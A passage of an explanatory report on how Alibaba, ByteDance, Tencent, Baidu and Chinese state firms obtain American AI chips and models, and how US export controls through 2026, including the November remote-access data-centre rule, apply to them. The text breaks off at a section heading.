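# Chinese technology companies and state-owned enterprises as buyers of American AI technology, and the US restrictions on them

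## The companies and the ways they obtain American AI technology

China's largest technology companies depend heavily on American-designed chips to train and run AI. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to sell the most powerful of these chips to China, and it has revised the rules repeatedly. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell an older model, the H200, to Chinese buyers it approved. In November 2026 it tightened the rules and began to require licences for data centres outside China that rent American chips to Chinese companies.

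Some of the buyers are private companies, such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which grew rich on shopping, video, games and search and now build their own AI models. Others belong to the Chinese state, such as the telephone operator China Mobile. American chip makers, AI developers and cloud operators (companies that rent out computing power over a network) have to work out which of these buyers they may serve, and on what terms.

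### The private companies

Alibaba is China's biggest e-commerce company by market share, and its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. It also runs a large cloud business, trains the Qwen family of AI models and owns a chip-design unit, T-Head. Alibaba (2026) reported revenue of 271.5 billion yuan ($40.5 billion) for July to September 2026, with 53% growth in AI cloud and computing services. That division took in 61 billion yuan, less than a third of it from AI-related products. According to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*, these products brought in 17.9 billion yuan ($2.7 billion), and their revenue has at least doubled year on year for thirteen straight quarters.

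Alibaba's capital spending on data centres, chips and other equipment rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion), and the company paid out 34.5 billion yuan more than it took in, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that changes in computing policy around the world might lead Alibaba to lower its long-term computing targets and investment plans, as 饶 (2026) reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

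ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin. It has never listed its shares, so outsiders know its finances mostly from leaks and letters to shareholders. The company says global investors hold about 60% of it, and its founders and employees about 20% each. It was valued at roughly $400 billion in a recent share buyback, according to Минфин's *Владелец TikTok ByteDance оценил компанию в $400 млрд* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. In the first half of 2026 it earned a net profit of $20 billion on revenue some 30% higher than a year before, according to The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) gives a net margin of 16.7%, which would imply revenue of around $120 billion for the half-year.

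ByteDance's AI products include Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, and Seedance, which generates video. Its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, sells models and computing to businesses. The company does not publish its AI revenue. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that ByteDance planned to spend more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) on equipment in 2026, with a larger share than before for Chinese chips, according to two people familiar with its plans.

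Tencent, based in Shenzhen, runs WeChat, a messaging app with 1.45 billion monthly users, and is one of the world's largest games companies. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, and its largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch-listed investment group. Tencent trains a family of AI models called Hy. In its results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), it reported that the newest, Hy4, ranked first among Chinese models on one ranking of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps). Tencent includes cloud revenue in a larger segment and doesn't publish a separate total, but The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that it grew 35% in the third quarter.

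Tencent's capital spending for July to September was 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion), more than the roughly 79 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to Reuters' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. That figure understates Tencent's demand for computing power. The Standard reports that its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan and would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing, which means Tencent paid about 86 billion yuan in advance that quarter.

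Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and trades on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong. It is by far the smallest of the four, with third-quarter revenue of 30.8 billion yuan ($4.6 billion) (Baidu, 2026). Despite its size, it has developed the ERNIE models, the Apollo Go driverless taxis and a chip unit, Kunlunxin. Revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose 94% to 8.2 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), and the part from renting out AI chips nearly tripled. Baidu's operations generated 2.8 billion yuan of cash, a small fraction of what Tencent or Alibaba spent on equipment in the same quarter.

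The four companies' AI revenues are hard to compare because Alibaba's cloud total includes ordinary web hosting, Baidu's breakdown comes from unaudited internal accounts, and ByteDance's figures are leaks. Spending is the better guide to what they want to buy, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance each spend far more than Baidu.

### State-owned enterprises

Unlike these companies, a central state-owned enterprise has the central government as an owner, through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), and the Communist Party and the state appoint its senior executives. It pursues both profit and the tasks that the government assigns. This is true even when its shares trade publicly. China Mobile's main operating company is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, but its state parent holds most of the shares. An American company selling to a private Chinese buyer has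 to ask whether the Chinese state could get the technology through that buyer, but because the state already owns China Mobile, the seller has to ask which part of the state will use the product and for what.

### Four routes to the technology

The simplest way for Chinese companies to get American computing power is to buy the chips. Nvidia needs a US licence for each Chinese buyer, and the chips pass through American territory so that the government can collect a 25% share of the sale. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports licensing records that a congressional committee released in November 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 150,000 advanced chips to Tencent, 75,000 to Alibaba and 43,000 to Baidu. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and a comparable chip from its American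 rival AMD.

However, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, citing Reuters reporting from earlier in the year, says that ten buyers, including ByteDance, had been cleared but no chips had been delivered. The buyers had held back after guidance from Beijing. The article gives a limit of 75,000 chips per company, half of what the committee's records show for Tencent, and the official records deserve more weight. Some sales followed, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of them in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It remains unclear how many of the 879,000 chips reached China.

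**Renting computing power abroad.** Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. A data-centre operator in a country such as Malaysia buys Nvidia hardware, usually with borrowed money, and the Chinese customer rents it and sends its work there over the network. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* recounts how the US restrictions of 2022 created an industry of such operators in South-east Asia.

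For example, Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, sought a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Malaysia, and ByteDance was to use the chips remotely. The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* reports that the banks stopped work on the loan when Washington announced the November rule. The Business Times' *'Data centre financing may hit the brakes'* reports similar arrangements for Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba rented capacity in Malaysia from Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Washington has accused of smuggling chips into China and that denies wrongdoing. Another operator, GMI Cloud, was raising $300 million for chips in Thailand to serve Tencent.

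Washington is concerned about overseas data centres because of how much computing power they could give China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that they could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) cites this forecast, which was made before the new rule.

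**Foreign foundries.** Alibaba and Baidu design their own AI chips, but China doesn't have enough advanced factories to make them. The companies can turn to foreign foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The leading foundries, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, rely on American equipment and software, so US law can apply to the chips they make for Chinese companies. In December 2019, Baidu and Samsung announced that Samsung would produce Baidu's first Kunlun AI chip.

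Chinese designers could for some time avoid part of the US controls by having their chips made at foreign foundries. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips designed in China, wherever they are made, as Garcia Herrero (2026) explains in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. Samsung and TSMC then held back some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited by Korea JoongAng Daily. Much of the argument over denying China American technology depends on how good Chinese chip designs are.

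**Using American AI models.** The last route is to pay for access to a model such as OpenAI's GPT, without buying any hardware. The customer sends the model text over the internet and receives its answers. In December 2023 the technology site The Verge reported that ByteDance had used OpenAI's models, through an account with Microsoft's cloud, while developing its own model. ByteDance replied that it had used GPT output only early on and had since removed it from its training data. OpenAI called the use minimal but suspended the account.

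OpenAI was worried about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can help a company with an inexpensive subscription build a rival product faster. ByteDance's researchers now disavow the practice. 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐* reports that in December 2026 Zhu Wenjia, a manager of ByteDance's model team, Seed, argued that distillation brings quick results but hides the signals from which a team learns.

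### Why the best customers are the most worrying

A small Chinese firm that wants two hundred chips earns an American supplier little and worries few people in Washington. Tencent is a more valuable customer because it can pay tens of billions of yuan in advance and has the engineers to link thousands of chips into a cluster, which works as a single machine for training one large model. But a cluster good enough to train a leading commercial model could also train one for an army or an intelligence service, and China has a policy, called military-civil fusion, of sharing technology between civilian organisations and the armed forces. American officials therefore treat the size of Tencent's orders as a measure of what the Chinese state might gain.

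Tencent rents out some of the chips it buys rather than keeping them all for WeChat. Its chief executive, Pony Ma, attributed part of its latest cloud growth to renting out more of them, according to Reuters. Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu also rent out computing. It is much harder for Nvidia to check who Tencent's cloud customers are than to check Tencent itself.

ByteDance's co-founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company trains its language models on orders of magnitude less data than the top American laboratories do, and that he expects no technical parity before 2029 or 2030, according to City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant*. This could be read as a reason for calm or as a reason to keep denying Chinese companies the chips. Zhang was also arguing for heavy spending, which gave him some incentive to stress the gap.

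### Who in Washington decides, and three ways to be refused

The Commerce Department matters most because its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export controls, decides on licences and keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled American goods without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has complained that Commerce moved too slowly against Megaspeed, but acknowledged that the department "has the pen".

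The Pentagon keeps its own list, the Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies". Congress passed the laws behind both lists, and its committees oversee how the departments apply them. Licensing records are normally confidential, but Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export-control statute to publish how many chips Commerce approved for Tencent.

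These lists do different things, though people often confuse them. Export controls make it illegal to ship a controlled chip without the required licence, however reputable the buyer. The Pentagon's list restricts who may do business with the US military and carries considerable stigma, but it does not forbid Nvidia to sell chips to anyone. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were all on it when the committee published their approvals.

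Suppliers can also refuse to supply Chinese companies. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China, shortly after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. No government rule required Nvidia to stop. Asked about it on television, Bessent said he expected no change in the policy that allows the sales, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. OpenAI also suspended ByteDance in 2023 under its own terms of service.

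For part of November, Tencent was on the Pentagon's blacklist and had Commerce's approval for 150,000 chips, but could not get an H200 from Nvidia. A supplier's refusal is the easiest of these barriers to lift because only the company has to decide, and Huang was back in charge of Nvidia before the end of the month.

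## US rules that depend on who the buyer is

A supplier that wants to sell to Tencent or ByteDance has to start with the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the product, the country it is going to, where the buyer has its headquarters, whether the buyer is on a government list, what the buyer will do with the product and, since November 2026, how much computing power is involved. Any one of these can be enough to require a licence, so a supplier has to check them all and cannot rely on a single list of permitted customers.

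### The product

The strictest rules cover advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. BIS decides which chips count as advanced mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-accumulate operations it can perform per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on (National Law Review, 2026). Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and AI models consist largely of this arithmetic.

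Since October 2023, a data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for China. Nvidia's H200 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832, more than three times the threshold. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of 54,000. The November 2026 rule did not change these technical limits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

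### The destination

China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS applies a presumption of denial to most applications to send advanced chips there. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some older chips, including the H200, to case-by-case review.

The US government attached conditions to the sales and published them in the Federal Register. The exporter has to show that American customers can still get enough of the chips, and that making them for China won't take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume of the same product shipped to US customers. The chips may not go to military users or serve military purposes. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers so that barred organisations cannot use the chips remotely.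 A third party also has to review the chips before they leave the United States, according to AP's *Sales of a Powerful Nvidia AI Chip to China Gets the Greenlight* (2026). The arrangement still excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

Under the volume limit, the number of H200s that China may receive depends on how many American customers still want that chip when they can buy Nvidia's newer models. The screening condition matters most to Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, because it makes them responsible for checking their own cloud customers.

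Since 19 November 2026 the same advanced chips have also needed a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS reviews applications case by case and considers how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials. It has also threatened import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. The United Arab Emirates has its own new requirement, with an exception for preapproved entities, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight.

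Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need the five-country licence, but the exporter must send BIS a monthly report that names the parties, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs.

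The list of five countries replaced a much wider plan. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into tiers with different allowances. It would also have controlled exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. Industry and several allies protested. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS formally removed the rule in November 2026.

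### The buyer's headquarters

A Chinese company can easily get round a rule based only on destination by having a subsidiary in Singapore take delivery. BIS dealt with this in October 2023 by introducing the headquarters test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A seller needs a licence to send an advanced chip anywhere in the world if the chip is for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country, a group that includes China. The United States counts Hong Kong as part of China for this purpose.

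Under the destination test, a German carmaker's factory in Shanghai needs licensed chips because it is in China. The headquarters test extends this requirement to the foreign offices of Chinese companies, such as a ByteDance office in Dublin. ByteDance and Tencent both have large foreign shareholders, but the test still covers them because they are headquartered in China.

A company might therefore try to escape the restrictions by moving its headquarters abroad or spinning off a foreign business. BIS anticipated this in the November 2026 rule, which requires chip sellers to find out whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a data centre's customers. Holland & Knight considers this an expansive reading of "ultimate parent" because it covers control as well as ownership.

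On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that licences are required for chip sales to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even when they operate outside China. China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of abusing export controls. But trade lawyers described the guidance as a clarification, because the subsidiaries were already under the same restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*. The guidance covered exporting chips to these companies, and whether they could rent chips owned by others was a harder question.

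Foreign foundries also have to consider where their customers are headquartered. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to the chips they make, but a foundry cannot always tell what a customer's chip is for, and the designer has a reason to understate the chip's performance. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) therefore required foundries and packaging companies, which assemble and test finished chips, to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip. They could overcome the presumption if, for example, the designer had BIS's approval or a trusted packaging company attested to the finished chip's characteristics.

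The November 2026 rule removed two of these exceptions for designers in China, designers with a parent company there, and designers in a number of other countries. These designers now generally need approved or authorised status. If a designer lacks it, the foundry needs a licence to deliver a restricted chip, whatever country the chip is going to. Before the change, a foundry might have been able to treat a chip from Alibaba's T-Head as unrestricted because a packaging company vouched for it. Now the foundry has to apply to BIS. The change also hurts companies with no ties to China. Holland & Knight warns that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorised", so those without BIS approval face immediate disruption.

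### The government lists

Alongside the Entity List, BIS keeps a Military End-User List, which covers organisations whose activities support military uses and carries a similar licence requirement (Kelley Drye, *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). The weakness of any list of names is that a listed company can set up another company to place its orders.

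In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the affiliates rule. Any entity owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations would face the same restrictions as its owners, and BIS would add the owners' stakes together (BIS, 2025). If one listed company held 30% of a cloud operator and another held 25%, the operator would face Entity List restrictions even though it was not itself listed.

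BIS suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025, about six weeks after issuing it. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026 the rule is not in force, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out.

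BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension. The new date matches the end of a trade truce in which the United States agreed to suspend the rule and Beijing agreed to suspend its restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). For now, whether half-owned subsidiaries of listed companies can buy American technology depends on negotiations over these minerals.

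The affiliates rule would change little for a ByteDance subsidiary that wants AI chips, because the headquarters test already covers it. It would matter much more to a large group with one listed member and dozens of subsidiaries that buy ordinary American equipment, because the headquarters test does not apply to that equipment. Many central state-owned enterprises are structured this way.

### The use

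A supplier also needs a licence if it knows that a product will be used for certain purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that such use is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

In May 2025 BIS applied this principle to rented computing power. It warned that supplying advanced chips to a data-centre operator that trains AI models for companies headquartered in China was a red flag, a sign of possible weapons or intelligence use that the supplier should investigate. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List. But the warning depended on a link to a military or intelligence purpose, and a seller could see that ByteDance was training a model without knowing what the Chinese army would do with it.

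In November 2026 BIS introduced a new control, arguing that any data centre above a certain size could train or run models that support cyber-espionage, disinformation or weapons design. Under this control, suppliers have to count the chips and establish who is using them, instead of finding evidence of a military purpose.

### The amount of computing power

The new control, section 744.24 of the regulations, is part of rule RIN 0694-AK50. When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it acknowledged that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), sees this as a sign of how divided the government was over having the rule at all. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which binds companies at once while the agency collects comments, in this case until mid-January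 2027.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other D:5 countries. To find the limit for a given chip, one divides 12,000,000 by its TPP. For the H200 the answer is 757.96, so the 758th chip crosses the line. The lawyers in the National Law Review did the same for other chips:

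| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This limit is low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer have 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice this limit. The limit of 758 H200s is about 0.5% of the number of chips Commerce approved for Tencent. Hardly any rental large enough to interest Tencent or ByteDance would stay below it.

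An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", separate sites that share work as a single pool, even if their only link is digital. But BIS applies the limit to each data centre rather than each customer, so ByteDance could apparently rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators without any of them passing it.

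Law firms differ on how the limit applies when two Chinese companies rent from the same operator. WilmerHale describes the count as covering all restricted companies' access there. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit in terms of a single restricted company and advises operators to keep a tally for each customer group. If Alibaba and ByteDance each rented 400 H200s at one site, a licence would be required under the first reading but not the second.

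The control also covers computing power that reaches a Chinese company through someone else. If a Singapore start-up rents the chips and trains a model for Alibaba, the data centre provides computing power "for" Alibaba. BIS includes customers that provide models to Chinese companies as well as those that train models for them. Read literally, that might cover an American AI developer that serves its model to Tencent from a data centre in Europe, if enough chips were involved.

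Chip sellers must investigate both the data centres that buy their chips and those data centres' customers. A seller must obtain the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including its findings on who owns or controls its customers, and be able to show them to BIS. If the data centre refuses or can't provide the information, the regulations presume that the seller knows of a forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt. Whenever a seller ships chips without a licence, it must also warn the recipient that serving Chinese companies above the threshold would require one.

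The obligations continue after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips to serve local banks and later starts renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to ByteDance, BIS treats the change as a new transfer within the country, and the operator needs a licence. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small the American share of the server's value.

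Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could cut them off from further American chips.

The control has a large gap because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and a chip in a Texas data centre has been neither exported nor transferred abroad. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review conclude that the control doesn't cover computing power that Chinese companies rent inside the United States.

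### Recommendation systems

BIS exempted data centres that provide computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which video or product to show a user next, reasoning that such centres don't pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance's TikTok and Douyin apps depend on ranking videos for each viewer, and Alibaba recommends goods to shoppers. Without the exemption, both companies could have needed licences to run their ordinary consumer businesses on rented American chips abroad.

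The exemption covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users. It excludes any system that generates new text, images, video or software, such as ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, its Seedance video generator and Alibaba's Qwen models. It also excludes any system that incorporates a generative model, so ByteDance might lose the exemption for TikTok's entire recommendation system if it added a language model to interpret what is in the videos.

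To use the exemption, the supplier must report the Chinese company's name, the amount of computing power and the checks it made. Katten, a law firm, points out a contradiction in BIS's text. The rule itself exempts recommender systems, but the explanation printed before it allows operators that already serve them to continue for 90 days and then requires a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

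Another problem with the reasoning behind the exemption is that computing power is partly interchangeable. A company that can recommend videos on American chips in Malaysia can keep more of its chips in China for training models. BIS can check what runs in the Malaysian data centre, but the exemption doesn't cover what the company does with the capacity it frees up at home.

### A thousand chips in Malaysia

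If a Malaysian company rents 1,000 of the 1,200 H200s in its data centre to ByteDance to train a language model, the arrangement needs a licence. The 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15,832,000, about a third above the threshold. ByteDance has its headquarters in China, and training a language model doesn't qualify for the recommender exemption.

Who needs a licence, and by when, depends on the timing. If the rental began before 19 November 2026, the Malaysian operator has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If the operator had been serving Malaysian customers and wants to switch the chips to ByteDance in December, it needs a licence first. If the chips haven't left the seller, the seller needs one, both because they are going to Malaysia and because of how they will be used there. An American operator wouldn't need a licence for Malaysia but would still need one to serve ByteDance,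 since WilmerHale finds no exception in the data-centre control for companies headquartered in the US.

If ByteDance cut its order to 700 chips, their combined TPP would be about 11,082,000, which is below the threshold. But ByteDance would still be using 58% of the data centre, and BIS maintains that the headquarters test applies when a Chinese company uses more than half of a centre's computing power. The same 700 chips in a data centre of 5,000 would trigger neither control. The requirement for Malaysia would still apply, but only to chips that hadn't yet arrived.

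BIS reviews applications under the data-centre control case by case, so it could approve the Malaysian rental. According to Katten, sales of chips to ByteDance itself remain under a presumption of denial, except for the lower-performance chips that may go to China or Macau under the January 2026 arrangement. If that is right, ByteDance would have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Beijing than of buying the same chips for one in Malaysia.

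### Whether renting was already unlawful

The 50% test in the example comes from the most disputed passage of the November rule. BIS maintains that the 2023 headquarters test was never limited to cases in which a Chinese company received the chips. The test applies to exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS reads "for" as including exports made on such a company's behalf. In its two examples, the Chinese company is either the buyer, directly or through others, or the exclusive or main remote user of the data centre, with more than 50% of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves voluntarily.

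Many South-east Asian data centres filled most of their capacity with one Chinese customer. On BIS's reading, a supplier that knowingly sent chips to such a centre without a licence broke the law at the time. The claim does not cover every rental to a Chinese company since 2023. A data centre that rented a fifth of its chips to ByteDance, for example, would have been within the rules.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, and reaffirmed it in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user. Wiley concludes that US export controls did not forbid such rentals before November 2026. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, more cautiously calls BIS's statements about past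 data centres "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The most awkward evidence for BIS is in the Federal Register of October 2023, in the same rule that introduced the headquarters test. BIS wrote that it was concerned that China might use rented computing power to undermine its earlier controls, and that it "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response", as Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* quotes it. If BIS had believed that the new test already covered the largest rentals, it would have had good reason to say so there.

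BIS's later conduct supports the same conclusion. The AI Diffusion Rule addressed renting only indirectly, by presuming that some cloud services for Chinese companies would lead to an illegal export of model weights. That would have been an odd approach if the largest rentals were already illegal. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access to chips, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. Congress has not passed the bill.

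BIS has a reasonable argument about the wording. "For an entity" is broader than "to an entity", and if ByteDance chose the chips, paid for them and had a Malaysian company take delivery, most people would say the chips were for ByteDance. The case for the 50% test is weaker. Nothing in the phrase "for an entity" suggests a cutoff at 50% of a data centre's computing power, and the lawyers cite no earlier notice of that figure. Nvidia told data-centre operators in early November 2026 that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. That was less than three weeks before the rule took effect, and it doesn't show that anyone applied the test in 2023.

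An operator or supplier that reports itself admits to breaking a rule that its lawyers may think did not exist, and one that stays silent risks losing access to American chips. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything.

BIS's authority to regulate chip rentals from now on is also open to question. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and renting out a chip that stays in its rack is none of these in the ordinary sense. BIS partly addresses this by treating a change in the chip's use as a transfer, but that may not cover a data centre that was already serving ByteDance before the rule and has changed nothing since. Operators must obtain licences for such existing services by 17 February, but WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified which prohibition those licences would lift.

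## The case for denying access

Some lawmakers and former officials want the United States to refuse advanced chips and computing power to China's large companies, even when the buyer is reputable. They include Brian Mast, who published the licensing records, and his fellow Republican John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, led a group of House Democrats who introduced a bill to block sales of the most advanced AI chips, including the H200 (Roy, 2025, *House Democrats Introduce Bill to Ban US AI Chip Sales to China*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, goes further than most. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, he recommends "denying the export of all AI chips to China".

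Supporters of denying access argue that the Chinese state can make companies help it, and they point to its policy of military-civil fusion. They add that nobody outside China can see what a buyer does with a chip, so an American seller has to assume that the Chinese military could use whatever Tencent can build.

### What Chinese law can compel

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they know of those efforts. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help. Under Article 28, people who obstruct the agencies risk up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The law does not exempt private companies. On a plain reading, it lets an intelligence officer ask Alibaba for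 time on its servers and bars Alibaba from telling Nvidia.

Scholars disagree about how much Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law adds. Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist on China's security agencies, argued on the legal site Lawfare in 2017 that the law moved Chinese legislation from defence against foreign spies towards offence. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who runs a site that translates Chinese laws, argued in 2024 that foreign readers make too much of Article 7. Those who read it narrowly cite its phrase "in accordance with law" and Article 8, which obliges the agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations.

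In 2018, lawyers for the telecoms company Huawei argued to American regulators that Chinese law gave the state no power to make Huawei plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American professor of Chinese law, replied that the wording of the law mattered little, because nothing in the Chinese system would stop the government from making the demand.

Clarke's reply is a stronger argument for denying access than Article 7. If officials can pressure a company regardless of what the law says, the risk would remain even if Beijing repealed the law. Article 7 is also a weak basis for claims about the army, because it concerns intelligence work. Two other laws are a better basis for those claims. The National Security Law of 2015 requires organisations to give necessary support to the security agencies and the relevant military bodies, and the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010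 lets the state requisition civilian property during a mobilisation.

### What military-civil fusion asks of a company

Military-civil fusion is a policy that is not based on a single statute. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission, chaired by Xi, to direct it. Most of the policy's instructions go to ministries, local governments, state-owned arms makers and universities.

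The policy influences private companies mainly through incentives. The armed forces have opened more of their contracts to private bidders, who need secrecy clearance and other qualifications, and local governments offer money and premises to firms whose technology the military wants. These measures do not create a general duty for private companies to hand over what they know.

American officials have often said that China's military-civil fusion strategy is removing the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, as the State Department did in 2020. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai disputed such accounts in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argued that much of the strategy remained an aspiration and that bureaucratic obstacles had slowed it. Chinese Communist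 Party documents now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often and refer instead to "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities". Scholars can read that as a change of label or of substance.

Supporters of denial don't need China's military-civil fusion policy to be compulsory, because the army can buy cloud services or language models from companies that sell them to anyone who pays. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on the army's published requests for bids as well as the fusion doctrine to conclude that nobody can separate the buyers of H200s from the military. The argument's strength depends on how much these companies actually sell to the army, which can't be determined from the fusion policy alone.

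### Why a seller cannot check

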